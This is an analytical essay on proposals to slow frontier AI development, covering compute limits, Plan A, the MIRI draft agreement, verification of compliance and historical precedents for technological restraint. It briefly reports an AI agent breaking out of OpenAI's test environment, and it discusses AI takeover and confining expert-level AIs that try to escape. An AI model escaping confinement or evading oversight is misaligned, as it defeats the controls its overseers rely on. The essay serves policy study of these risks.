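An earlier version, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), avoided deciding which research counts as safety work. It would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on research whose code and results they publish. A company that used the 25% for research on improving its models would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. The published research might be less useful for safety, however, because companies would avoid testing their newest and most secret methods in it.

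The August post also included three other options:

- a complete but temporary pause in improving frontier models
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research
- a ceiling on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as 1% a month

A risk ceiling would slow companies only when slowing made them safer, so the group considered it the best option in principle. A fixed share of compute gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, but the group would rather gain it later, when AI is more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. Under a risk ceiling, however, outside assessors would have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, under pressure from the companies they were assessing. The proposed ceiling is also high, since three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for a year and a half would together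 have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The effect on safety also depends on where the freed compute goes. In the imaginary company above, about 70% of it goes to customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that instead takes compute from customers, mostly early on, and gives it to safety research. Capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Also cutting capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point under the best rule Gan tested.

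This result suggests that a company could reduce its risk a good deal without slowing down. The model sets a deadline for every capability, which rules out long delays, so the result doesn't show whether they would be useful. The percentages also depend on how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, and nobody has measured that.

Larsen and Dean expect that their proposed one-year delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to spend the year setting up either Plan A or the MIRI agreement.

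### Stop, or continue slowly?

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who enforces it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some AI research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Possibly decades | Proven alignment methods and a monitored global project |
| Aguirre's caps | Training compute and running speed of each network | Governments acting together | Indefinitely | A collective decision to go further |
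| Plan A | The capability of new models | Each government at home, with rivals checking | From 2029 to 2040, or longer | Confidence that AIs are aligned |
| AI Nanny | Any AI much stronger than itself, and other dangerous technologies | The Nanny | Until people understand the risks, or forever | Better understanding of how to proceed safely |
| Compute reallocation | The share of compute used to make AI more capable | Companies and auditors, later regulators | About a year | A stronger agreement |

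The main disagreement is whether to stop AI development or continue it slowly. The MIRI researchers and Aguirre would stop before AI can outdo the best human experts. The AI Futures Project would let AI reach that level and then use it.

Scher and colleagues would stop earlier for two main reasons. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, so a plan to halt just below the danger level could overshoot. They also doubt that AI can solve alignment, because the first human-level systems may not be capable enough to do it quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use.

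One argument for continuing slowly is that a halt may not last. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years, and arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades but have expired. A world that stopped for twenty years and made little progress on alignment would face the same race again, with better chips. Kokotajlo's doubts about human researchers also support continuing slowly, since a halt that keeps AI weak deprives those researchers of its help.

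Much therefore depends on whether people can get useful safety research from expert-level AIs while keeping them confined. The evidence so far is discouraging, because the agent that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 ran on weaker models than the ones Plan A would confine. Plan A's data centres would be far more secure than that environment, but nobody has built one. Until somebody builds one and tests it against AIs that try to escape, the MIRI researchers have the stronger argument about what to do first.

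Plan A and the MIRI agreement would both begin with a deal between the United States and China, a search for the chips, and a halt to training new frontier models. Plan A would raise its ceiling only after that. The early conflict would be over algorithms, because Plan A calls for publishing new training methods and the MIRI agreement would forbid research into them. Governments could later raise a ceiling they had set too low, but they could not take back a published method, so keeping both options open would mean delaying publication, even though safety researchers would learn less in the meantime.

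## How much time would a slowdown buy, and could it be checked?

How long a slowdown delays a milestone depends on whether it acts on chips, algorithms or both. Suppose, for illustration, that a milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, that compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year, so the milestone is log 1,000 ÷ log 7.5 = 3.4 years away.

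If governments froze the amount of compute, only the algorithms would improve, and the milestone would be log 1,000 ÷ log 3 = 6.3 years away. If they also halved the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, efficiency would take two years to triple instead of one, and the milestone would be 12.6 years away.

Halving algorithmic progress and stopping compute growth reinforce each other. If compute kept growing, the halving would delay the milestone by 1.3 years. If compute had stopped growing, it would add 6.3 years, because algorithms would then be the only source of progress.

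### How fast do compute and algorithms improve?

The 2.5-fold figure matches one estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown faster, at about fivefold a year since 2020, because companies have also used more of their chips for each training run and trained for longer. The compute used in a single run cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever, so the lower figure is safer for a forecast of several years.

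Estimates of algorithmic progress are less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that the gain could be tenfold a year or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions changes certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

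The delay depends heavily on these inputs:

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | No slowdown | Compute frozen | Compute frozen, algorithmic progress halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 3.4 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | 10-fold | 2.1 years | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |

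If algorithms improve tenfold a year, freezing compute buys less than a year. It also buys less time if compute growth was about to slow anyway, as in the third row. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect such a slowdown. Larger projects take longer, and investors will want to see the returns from one step before they pay for the next.

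All of these rows assume that algorithms improve at the same pace whether or not compute grows. This is doubtful, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start from the steady growth of both compute and METR's time horizon from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute also leads to better algorithms, and they derive that the time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the time horizon, and a long freeze would eventually stop it. A freeze would buy much more than 2.9 years. But the model rules out a singularity driven by software alone, so it can't show what would happen if automated researchers kept improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips.

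A cap on the share of compute used for research, by contrast, cuts research compute once and then lets it grow again. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share falls behind by less than people might expect. At the illustrative growth rates, a company that loses half its compute falls four months behind, and one that loses 90% falls 14 months behind. By the same arithmetic, the cut from 64% to 15% in Larsen and Dean's example causes a delay of about nine months, compared with their rough estimate of a year. It makes sense that their estimate is somewhat longer, since a company with less research compute would also improve its algorithms more slowly.

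### Chips that accumulate during a freeze

A freeze buys less time if factories keep making chips. Suppose that governments forbid AI developers to use any extra compute for three years. Algorithms alone raise effective compute 27-fold in that time. When the freeze ends, developers can use whatever chips have accumulated:

| Chip stock during the three-year freeze | Size of stock at the end | Time to the milestone | Delay |
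|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | unchanged | 4.8 years | 1.4 years |
| Grows at half the usual logarithmic rate | 4 times as large | 4.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Grows as usual | 16 times as large | 3.4 years | none |

In the last row, three years' growth in compute arrives in a single day, and developers are exactly where they would have been without the freeze. A longer freeze would still delay the milestone, because nobody could use the extra chips until it ended. After five years, the stock would be 98 times as large. The milestone would come on the day the freeze ended, 1.6 years later than without it, and effective compute would be 24 times the required level.

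Kokotajlo said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he fears a tenfold or hundredfold increase in compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year, those increases would take 2.5 and 5 years respectively, so his numbers are reasonable for a deal meant to last a decade.

The last row of the table is the worst case. Developers would need months to train new models on the extra chips, and fewer people would buy chips if they could not use them to develop AI. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that AI progress attracts money and researchers and helps generate data, so a pause could slow the growth of all three. However, companies would still have a reason to buy chips, because they could make money by selling access to their existing models. The AI Futures Project also expects engineers to keep finding cheaper ways to run models even if governments stop all frontier training.

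### Slowing the feedback loop

These calculations assume steady growth, which may not continue once AI does AI research. In the standard self-improvement model, the time to the singularity is 1 ÷ (ε × g), where g is the initial growth rate and ε is λ − β. Halving c, the constant coefficient in the growth equation, halves g without changing ε, so it doubles the time to the singularity. In the worked example by Li and colleagues, that time rises from 16.65 to 33.3 months.

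The coefficient c is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, governments would have to halve the compute available for research to halve c. With the example's λ of 1.40, a 39% cut would be enough. Neither cut changes the returns ratio r, so either would delay the model's singularity but not prevent it.

A slowdown adds much less time if it starts late. After 15 months of the example, progress is ten times as fast as at the start and 1.7 months remain. Halving c at that point adds another 1.7 months. A government that waited for unmistakable acceleration would therefore gain about a tenth of the delay it would have gained by halving c at the start. The AI available by then might be more useful for safety research, but people would have little time to use it.

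A rule that lengthens each round of the loop, such as the nine-month minimum age that the AI Futures Project suggested for models used in AI research, could work better. In the mathematical model, any fixed delay prevents a singularity, and a longer delay also slows the growth that remains. The logarithm of software efficiency eventually doubles every 6.4 months with a three-month delay and about every 19 months with a nine-month delay, because the doubling time is proportional to the delay. This result applies only if every improvement waits nine months, including new methods that make old models run faster, which the proposed rule might not cover.

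### What inspectors could count

A rule buys this time only if people obey it, and rival governments will want evidence that they do. Compute is the easiest thing to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives four reasons: advanced AI needs compute, inspectors can measure it, a small number of organisations hold most of it, and governments can control it.

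The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. The largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. A government would struggle to hide one from a rival with satellites. Scher and colleagues list several other sources of evidence, each of which covers some gaps in the others:

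| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | What the chips are doing |
| Satellite images and site visits | Where the large data centres are | Which models they train or run |
| Electricity use | Whether a site is larger or busier than its owner declared | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
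| Declared workloads | How a company divides its compute | Whether its descriptions are accurate |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared projects and false descriptions | Anything the staff do not know or will not tell |

The declared workload is the hardest of these to check. Inspectors first need to establish whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and they must do so without seeing customers' conversations or company secrets. Engineers are working on monitoring devices for this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that governments could check rules on AI in data centres after a few years of serious effort. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for Plan A is one to two years away.

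Those years matter, because AI could take over AI research before the tools are ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a non-expert's survey of the field, David (in Somerville) (2026) plausibly concludes that governments that agreed to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them turn the data centres back on. Inspectors can tell from outside whether a building is drawing power, but they need access to its computers to learn what they are doing, so a strict halt is possible sooner than a moderate slowdown.

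### The claims for Plan A

Plan A's supporters think each side could account for nearly all of the other's chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Size and power use support these figures for the largest data centres, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC support them for most of the rest. The evidence is weaker for the last few per cent, because nobody can directly count chips missing from the records.

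Rodriguez and Cox also report that the first monitoring equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. This forecast comes from the plan's supporters, and engineers have not finished the devices. But the plan could still work if the true cost were ten times as high, because owners would rather pay 1–10% more for a data centre than close it.

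The third claim is that a covert project could not keep up. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government which hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The illustrative growth rates allow a rough check. In the plan, the deal comes about a year before AI would have taken over AI research. One year's growth in effective compute is a factor of 7.5, and a project with 1.5% of the chips starts 67 times behind, so its algorithms have to become 500 times as efficient:

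| Algorithmic progress available to the covert project | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 2.7 years |
| Threefold a year | 5.7 years |
| Half that rate on a logarithmic scale | 11.3 years |

The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed than this check, but the check shows that "more than a decade" requires slow algorithmic progress. A covert team would have few chips for experiments and would improve its algorithms slowly on its own. But under Plan A, it could also use the published research of every company in the agreement. The openly monitored projects would stay ahead while they kept advancing. The plan would stop them at about the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and a covert project could then start to catch up.

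### Ideas and efficiency gains

Plan A proposes delaying superintelligence by ten years. To delay the thousandfold milestone by the same amount, governments would have to hold the growth of effective compute to 1.67-fold a year. In the example, algorithmic progress alone raises effective compute faster than that, so freezing chips would not be enough. Governments would also have to cut the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress by more than half, and algorithms are much harder to inspect than chips.

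A better training method may take only a few pages to describe, and researchers can memorize it. Interviews might reveal a large team working on forbidden methods, but a small group could discover something that nobody else knew to ask about. Epoch AI thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, inspectors who looked only for new algorithms would miss an important source of improvement, and high-quality data is no easier to detect from outside.

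Efficiency gains also weaken any fixed limit on compute. The MIRI draft would let people own up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Today's largest data centre has about 94,000 times that capacity. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in about ten years 16 chips could do what that data centre can do now.

The wait could be far shorter. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the training compute of successive models that reach the same score on a capability index. The compute needed to match an existing capability fell about 60-fold a year, and at that rate the same limit would last less than three years. This estimate depends on subjective weights for different capability levels. It also measures catching up, which is easier than reaching a new level, so it is a poor replacement for the threefold rate in the first calculation.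 But the catch-up rate is the relevant one for a limit meant to stop people from reproducing a known dangerous system. That rate might fall if everybody stopped at once, because latecomers learn from stronger models and from methods that others have already tested.

Inspectors will also have trouble classifying some research. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to combine safety and capabilities work. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful. Companies also know far more about their own projects than regulators do.

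### Cotra on open research

Cotra, who works at METR, argues in a post on Planned Obsolescence that outsiders could classify research more easily if companies published all of it. Under Plan A's "total research transparency", anyone could see almost everything that a company's own researchers see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would remain protected.

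Cotra argues that checking compliance would then be almost trivial, because people could look for themselves. Regulators would not have to foresee every case when they wrote a rule, because if a company broke the spirit of the rule, many informed outsiders could object at once. They would include researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a strong motive to speak up.

Cotra contrasts this with METR's recent investigation of the risk of losing control of AI at several companies. METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish related to that risk. It could ask whether a model used a particular worrying design, but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss them. Investigators working this way can check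 for dangers they already suspect, but are likely to miss others.

Cotra admits that full transparency would be hard to achieve, because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects that outside auditors will probably have to do the checking with more limited access. Every published method also reduces the compute needed to build a dangerous system, so a policy of publishing research to make it easier to check would also help anyone doing undeclared research. Whether publication would help or hurt a slowdown overall depends on how much of the progress outsiders could use without a large data centre, which nobody has measured well.

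### Disclosures of compute use

The audited reports of compute use that the AI Futures Project proposed in November would require much less openness. They would also help enforce rules that do not mention compute, such as Lifland's example of a delay before a company may use new models internally. Such a rule would have little effect if auditors could see only some of the company's chips. The reports would let a company prove that it was keeping to an agreed limit, though they would not slow AI development by themselves.

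Larsen and Dean concede that their basic auditing method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They think additional measures could keep the error small. Small errors would do limited harm, since progress depends on the logarithm of compute. At the illustrative growth rates, a company that secretly did 50% more research than the rules allowed would gain about two and a half months. Auditors therefore need to catch a company that is doing several times as much research as it reports, but they don't need to account for every chip.

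The method could start with interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers, which the August post suggests might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute if the penalties were harsh enough. The AI Futures Project would prefer auditors with as much access as a privileged employee. Domestic regulators could probably get such access sooner than a foreign rival, so disclosures suit a national slowdown better than a treaty between governments that distrust each other.

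### Who judges the evidence?

An essay by Algorism, drafted with the help of AI systems, argues that Plan A can count compute but cannot verify the conduct of the people in charge. Even with perfect records, someone has to decide whether a discrepancy is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project, and whether a company's safety argument is sound. The threat of losing its data centres may deter a government from cheating, but it does not stop an official from explaining away an awkward result.

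The plan's own list of possible failures supports this criticism. In several of these failures, the monitoring works, but regulators defer too much to the companies, or officials underestimate a risk because they want their project to succeed. Algorism proposes a code of conduct that would commit leaders to telling the truth when doing so is against their interests and to repairing the harm they cause. This remedy is weak because a leader's sincerity is at least as hard to verify as a training run.

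Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, notes that Plan A describes in detail how governments would make compute visible to each other but lacks procedures for deciding what to do next. Negotiators for the two governments could do more about this gap, for instance by agreeing beforehand that an unexplained group of chips above a certain size triggers an inspection within days, and that refusing the inspection suspends the other side's obligations. It would then be harder for officials to talk themselves out of acting on a count of chips, though they would still have to use their own judgement about an unfamiliar algorithm.

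## Have societies held back other technologies?

Some people expect any slowdown to fail, however well governments monitor it, because they think someone will eventually build any useful technology. There are enough historical cases of restraint to test that claim, but most involve technologies that someone already had.

### The completion conjecture

The most careful form of the claim is the "technological completion conjecture" in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Under this conjecture, if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. People who repeat the idea often leave out the condition.

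Bostrom argues that neglected technologies become easier to develop over time. Instruments and general knowledge improve until even a tiny effort succeeds, or people reach the same capability by another route. In his view, funding decisions change the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually arrive.

He names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence would aim for the second outcome, so anyone who cites the conjecture against such a ban is assuming the ban would fail.

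The conjecture also gives no dates, so it is consistent with a delay of ten years or five hundred. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability may never use it.

### How technology came to look self-driving

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces how forecasters came to see AI as inevitable. In 1983 Vinge was more confident that a singularity would come than about how it would happen, and called the technical process "not important". Ten years later he added a social explanation, arguing that superhuman machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Kurzweil extended the trend in computer chips into a law that begins with the Big Bang, and called the singularity humanity's destiny. Altman wrote in 2021 of an "unstoppable" future. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, combined economic explanations with the idea that technology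 follows its own logic.

Bostrom was more cautious and treated the outcome as likely, not certain. In *Superintelligence* he relied on surveys of experts instead of growth curves, but Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents had absorbed the same ideas. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run.

The history of a belief does not show that it is false. Some of the paper's sceptical evidence also looks weaker now than when it was published, such as the worry that AI trained on human work could not do better than humans. Its strongest point is about Vinge's social mechanism. A company that thinks somebody will build superintelligence anyway has a reason to get there first, and if enough companies think so, they make the prediction come true. Such predictions are therefore weak evidence that nobody could have stopped.

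### Experiments that scientists chose not to do

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague warned that the bacteria might spread cancer, and she dropped the plan. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that by the summer of 1973 another of Berg's students, working with two established scientists, had cloned animal genes in bacteria. Mertz's caution delayed gene cloning by two years at most.

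Collective restraint worked better. *Trust in Science* describes a letter that Berg and other leading biologists published in July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment. One kind added genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to self-copying DNA, and the other joined such DNA to genes from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that they all complied.

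In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. The most dangerous work required airlocks and protective clothing, and some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a history by the National Library of Medicine, notes that legislators proposed various controls but passed none. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold the money.

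The restraint was deliberate, and the full halt lasted seven months. Commercial pressure was building even during the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and Genentech, the first big gene-splicing company, was founded in 1976. Yi records that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. The dangers turned out to be minimal, and the NIH relaxed many of the rules. Berg doubts that the same method would settle disputes where people have money or deep moral convictions at stake.

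Human reproductive cloning has stayed off limits for longer. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and within a year 19 European countries had signed a protocol against cloning people. Britain passed a law against it in 2001, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned person.

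Governments and scientists intended this restraint, but they gave up little by it. Few people want a genetic copy of themselves, and most infertile couples have better options. The method was also alarming because the Scottish team got only one lamb from 277 attempts. Grace counts cloning among the valuable technologies that caution has held back, but its value is doubtful. Gene editing, which she also lists, has more obvious uses. The taboo against editing the genes of babies did not stop the first person determined to break it, a Chinese scientist who went to prison for doing so.

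### Weapons that governments gave up or never built

The United States abandoned biological weapons that worked. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that by 1969 the American military had approved seven agents and could produce 650 tons a month. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that President Nixon ended the programme that November, when he was under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The Biological Weapons Convention, which was signed in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for inspections.

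The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Davis says that its leaders considered the treaty worthless and could not believe the Americans had been foolish enough to disarm. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviets set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology organisation. At its height it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, and the defence ministry employed perhaps 15,000 more.

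In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. Western governments became sure of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme only after two senior scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. Iraq, which had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but not yet ratified it, also built a secret arsenal.

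The convention's record is better than this suggests. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) counts 188 member states and no documented biological attack by one state on another in fifty years. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention much of the credit for keeping these weapons from becoming widespread. Nuclear weapons must also have helped, because they gave the strongest states another way to threaten mass destruction. Negotiations on a protocol to strengthen the convention stopped in 2001, and the convention still has no formal verification system. The working group now trying to agree on improvements holds its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*.

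Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Governments later restrained the spread of the bomb to more countries, chiefly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. They used inspections, export controls and pressure. Many governments also chose not to build the bomb because of its cost and because nuclear-armed allies protected them.

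*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) reports that the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas some models predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. Those predictions may have been alarmist, so the trend before the treaty is a fairer comparison. Between 1945 and 1964, four countries followed the United States in acquiring nuclear weapons, one every 4.75 years on average. At that rate, there would be about 18 nuclear-armed states today.

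The treaty has not brought disarmament. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that slightly more were available for use than a year before. In May the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

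### Reactors and encryption

Civil nuclear power is the clearest case of a profitable industry that societies held back. Italians voted against it in 1987 and closed their reactors. Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors and shut the last one in 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but safety rules there made plants ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Regulation probably had a smaller effect than that, because high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry.

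Opponents wanted to stop nuclear plants from being built, but some of the slowdown was an unintended result of their efforts. Builders normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, and reactors followed that pattern until around 1970. With fewer orders and fewer small experiments, engineers learned more slowly, and plants stayed expensive. Restraint has now lasted more than fifty years in some countries, while France built dozens of reactors. AI Impacts estimates that holding back costs some countries billions of dollars a year and leads to thousands of deaths a year, mainly from pollution from other fuels.

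American controls on encryption failed much sooner. The government treated cryptography as a munition until 1996. Americans could use any encryption at home, but a company needed a licence to export a strong product. The government wanted American intelligence to be able to read foreign messages. Companies such as Netscape sold a weak version abroad, with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France tried enough of them to break a message in eight days.

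In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials kept a copy of each key. A researcher soon found a way round the key-copying system, hardly anyone bought the chip, and the government had abandoned the plan by 1996. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, had been spreading around the world since 1991. Its supporters printed the code as a book because the export rules did not cover books. Online shopping needed strong encryption, foreign firms were willing to sell it, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits. The controls had kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for several years, although anyone who seriously wanted it could still get it.

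### Where AI stands

The six cases differ on five features that could explain why some restraints held:

| Technology | Commercial value | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Substitutes | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low in 1974, then rising fast | A small research community | Fairly high, since scientists publish | Other experiments | Enough for a pause |
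| Human cloning | Low | Many laboratories | Low until a birth | Fertility treatment | Very wide |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | Dozens of states | Low | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Wide |
| Nuclear weapons | Almost none, but high military value | Dozens of states | High | Protection by an ally | Wide |
| Civil nuclear power | High, but hard to capture | Dozens of states | Very high | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Disputed |
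| Encryption | High | Thousands of programmers | Low | Poor | Slight |
| Advanced AI | Very high | A few companies now, more later | High for data centres, low for algorithms | Existing AI, for many uses | Disputed |

These ratings are judgements, and with six cases and five features, several explanations would fit equally well. Encryption scores poorly on every feature, and its controls collapsed soonest. But no single feature explains the outcomes. Biological weapons stayed rare even though cheating was easy to hide, and reactors stayed unbuilt despite their value.

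Of the factors compared, commercial value is the least favorable to restraining AI. The benefits of nuclear power went largely to people who breathed cleaner air without paying for it, while AI companies collect their benefits as revenue. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion a year by July. Where restraints on other technologies lasted, developers had less to lose.

AI resembles both nuclear weapons and encryption in how many actors can develop it and how visible their work is. Training a frontier model requires scarce chips in huge buildings, as making a bomb requires uranium or plutonium from large plants. But algorithms, like encryption code, can be carried across a border in a book. AI Impacts adds that a half-built reactor is obvious, whereas a data centre that trains an AI may look much like one that updates a search engine.

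AI may also resemble nuclear weapons only until somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, after which it would look much more like encryption. Inspectors would then have to watch even small groups of chips that could run the model, which might be prohibitively difficult, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

Substitutes help to delay AI more than they first appear to. A hospital or a software firm can benefit a good deal from existing AI, much as Italy could burn gas instead of using nuclear power. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence has no such substitute. Experts are divided, and AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Such a disaster might bring agreement, but not necessarily on a sensible rule. AI Impacts thinks Chernobyl was a strong argument for careful reactor design, yet much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

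AI also differs in how many violations the world could survive. A country that builds half as many nuclear reactors cuts its risk from them by about half. But if a single superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, a rule would fail if even one government broke it. By that standard, the Biological Weapons Convention failed within two years of its signing, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has failed too. Only the 1974 moratorium and, as far as anyone knows, the taboo on human cloning have met it.

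### Technologies that nobody remembers

These six cases are a poor sample because they are famous. The hydrogen bomb is well known because governments built and tested it. The physicist Edward Teller also wanted a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but few people remember it because it never got beyond plans. A history of inventions will therefore make restraint look rarer than it was.

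AI Impacts has tried to correct this by collecting what it calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines them as cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have investigated:

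- nuclear power
- trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine
- geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet

It adds about a dozen plausible cases that nobody there has studied, from airships to recreational drugs.

AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of that amount in costs, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments. But the taboo on discussing it faded quickly after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

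The collection has the opposite bias from a history of inventions, because its compilers looked for cases of restraint. A list of twenty rejected technologies would look the same whether societies had rejected twenty out of forty or twenty out of four thousand. It is also hard to establish why societies held back a technology. Airships may just have been a bad investment, and AI Impacts says its main doubt about its own cases is whether anyone able to pursue the technologies would have captured much of their value.

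A fair test needs a list of cases chosen without regard to how they turned out. The list for nuclear weapons comes closest, because historians have searched for every weapons programme, including the abandoned ones. More than thirty countries started or considered a programme, and most gave up. This is good evidence against the claim that states always build what would make them stronger, at least when the technology is expensive and other states are watching.

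### Delay and permanent prohibition

In four of the six cases, somebody already had the technology, and the restraint limited who else could have it or what they could do with it. Those cases are more relevant to slowing the spread of AI than to postponing superintelligence. In the other two, recombinant DNA and human cloning, people held back from steps that, for the most part, nobody had taken yet. The halt on recombinant DNA lasted seven months. The one on human cloning, a field with few customers, has lasted almost thirty years.

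None of this refutes the completion conjecture, which allows for any finite delay. Human cloning might eventually prove to be a counterexample, but thirty years is far too short to tell. The record does show that useful technologies don't always arrive as soon as somebody can build them. Societies have repeatedly delayed them by a decade or more, even against strong military and commercial interests, although usually with some cheating or with other countries going ahead.

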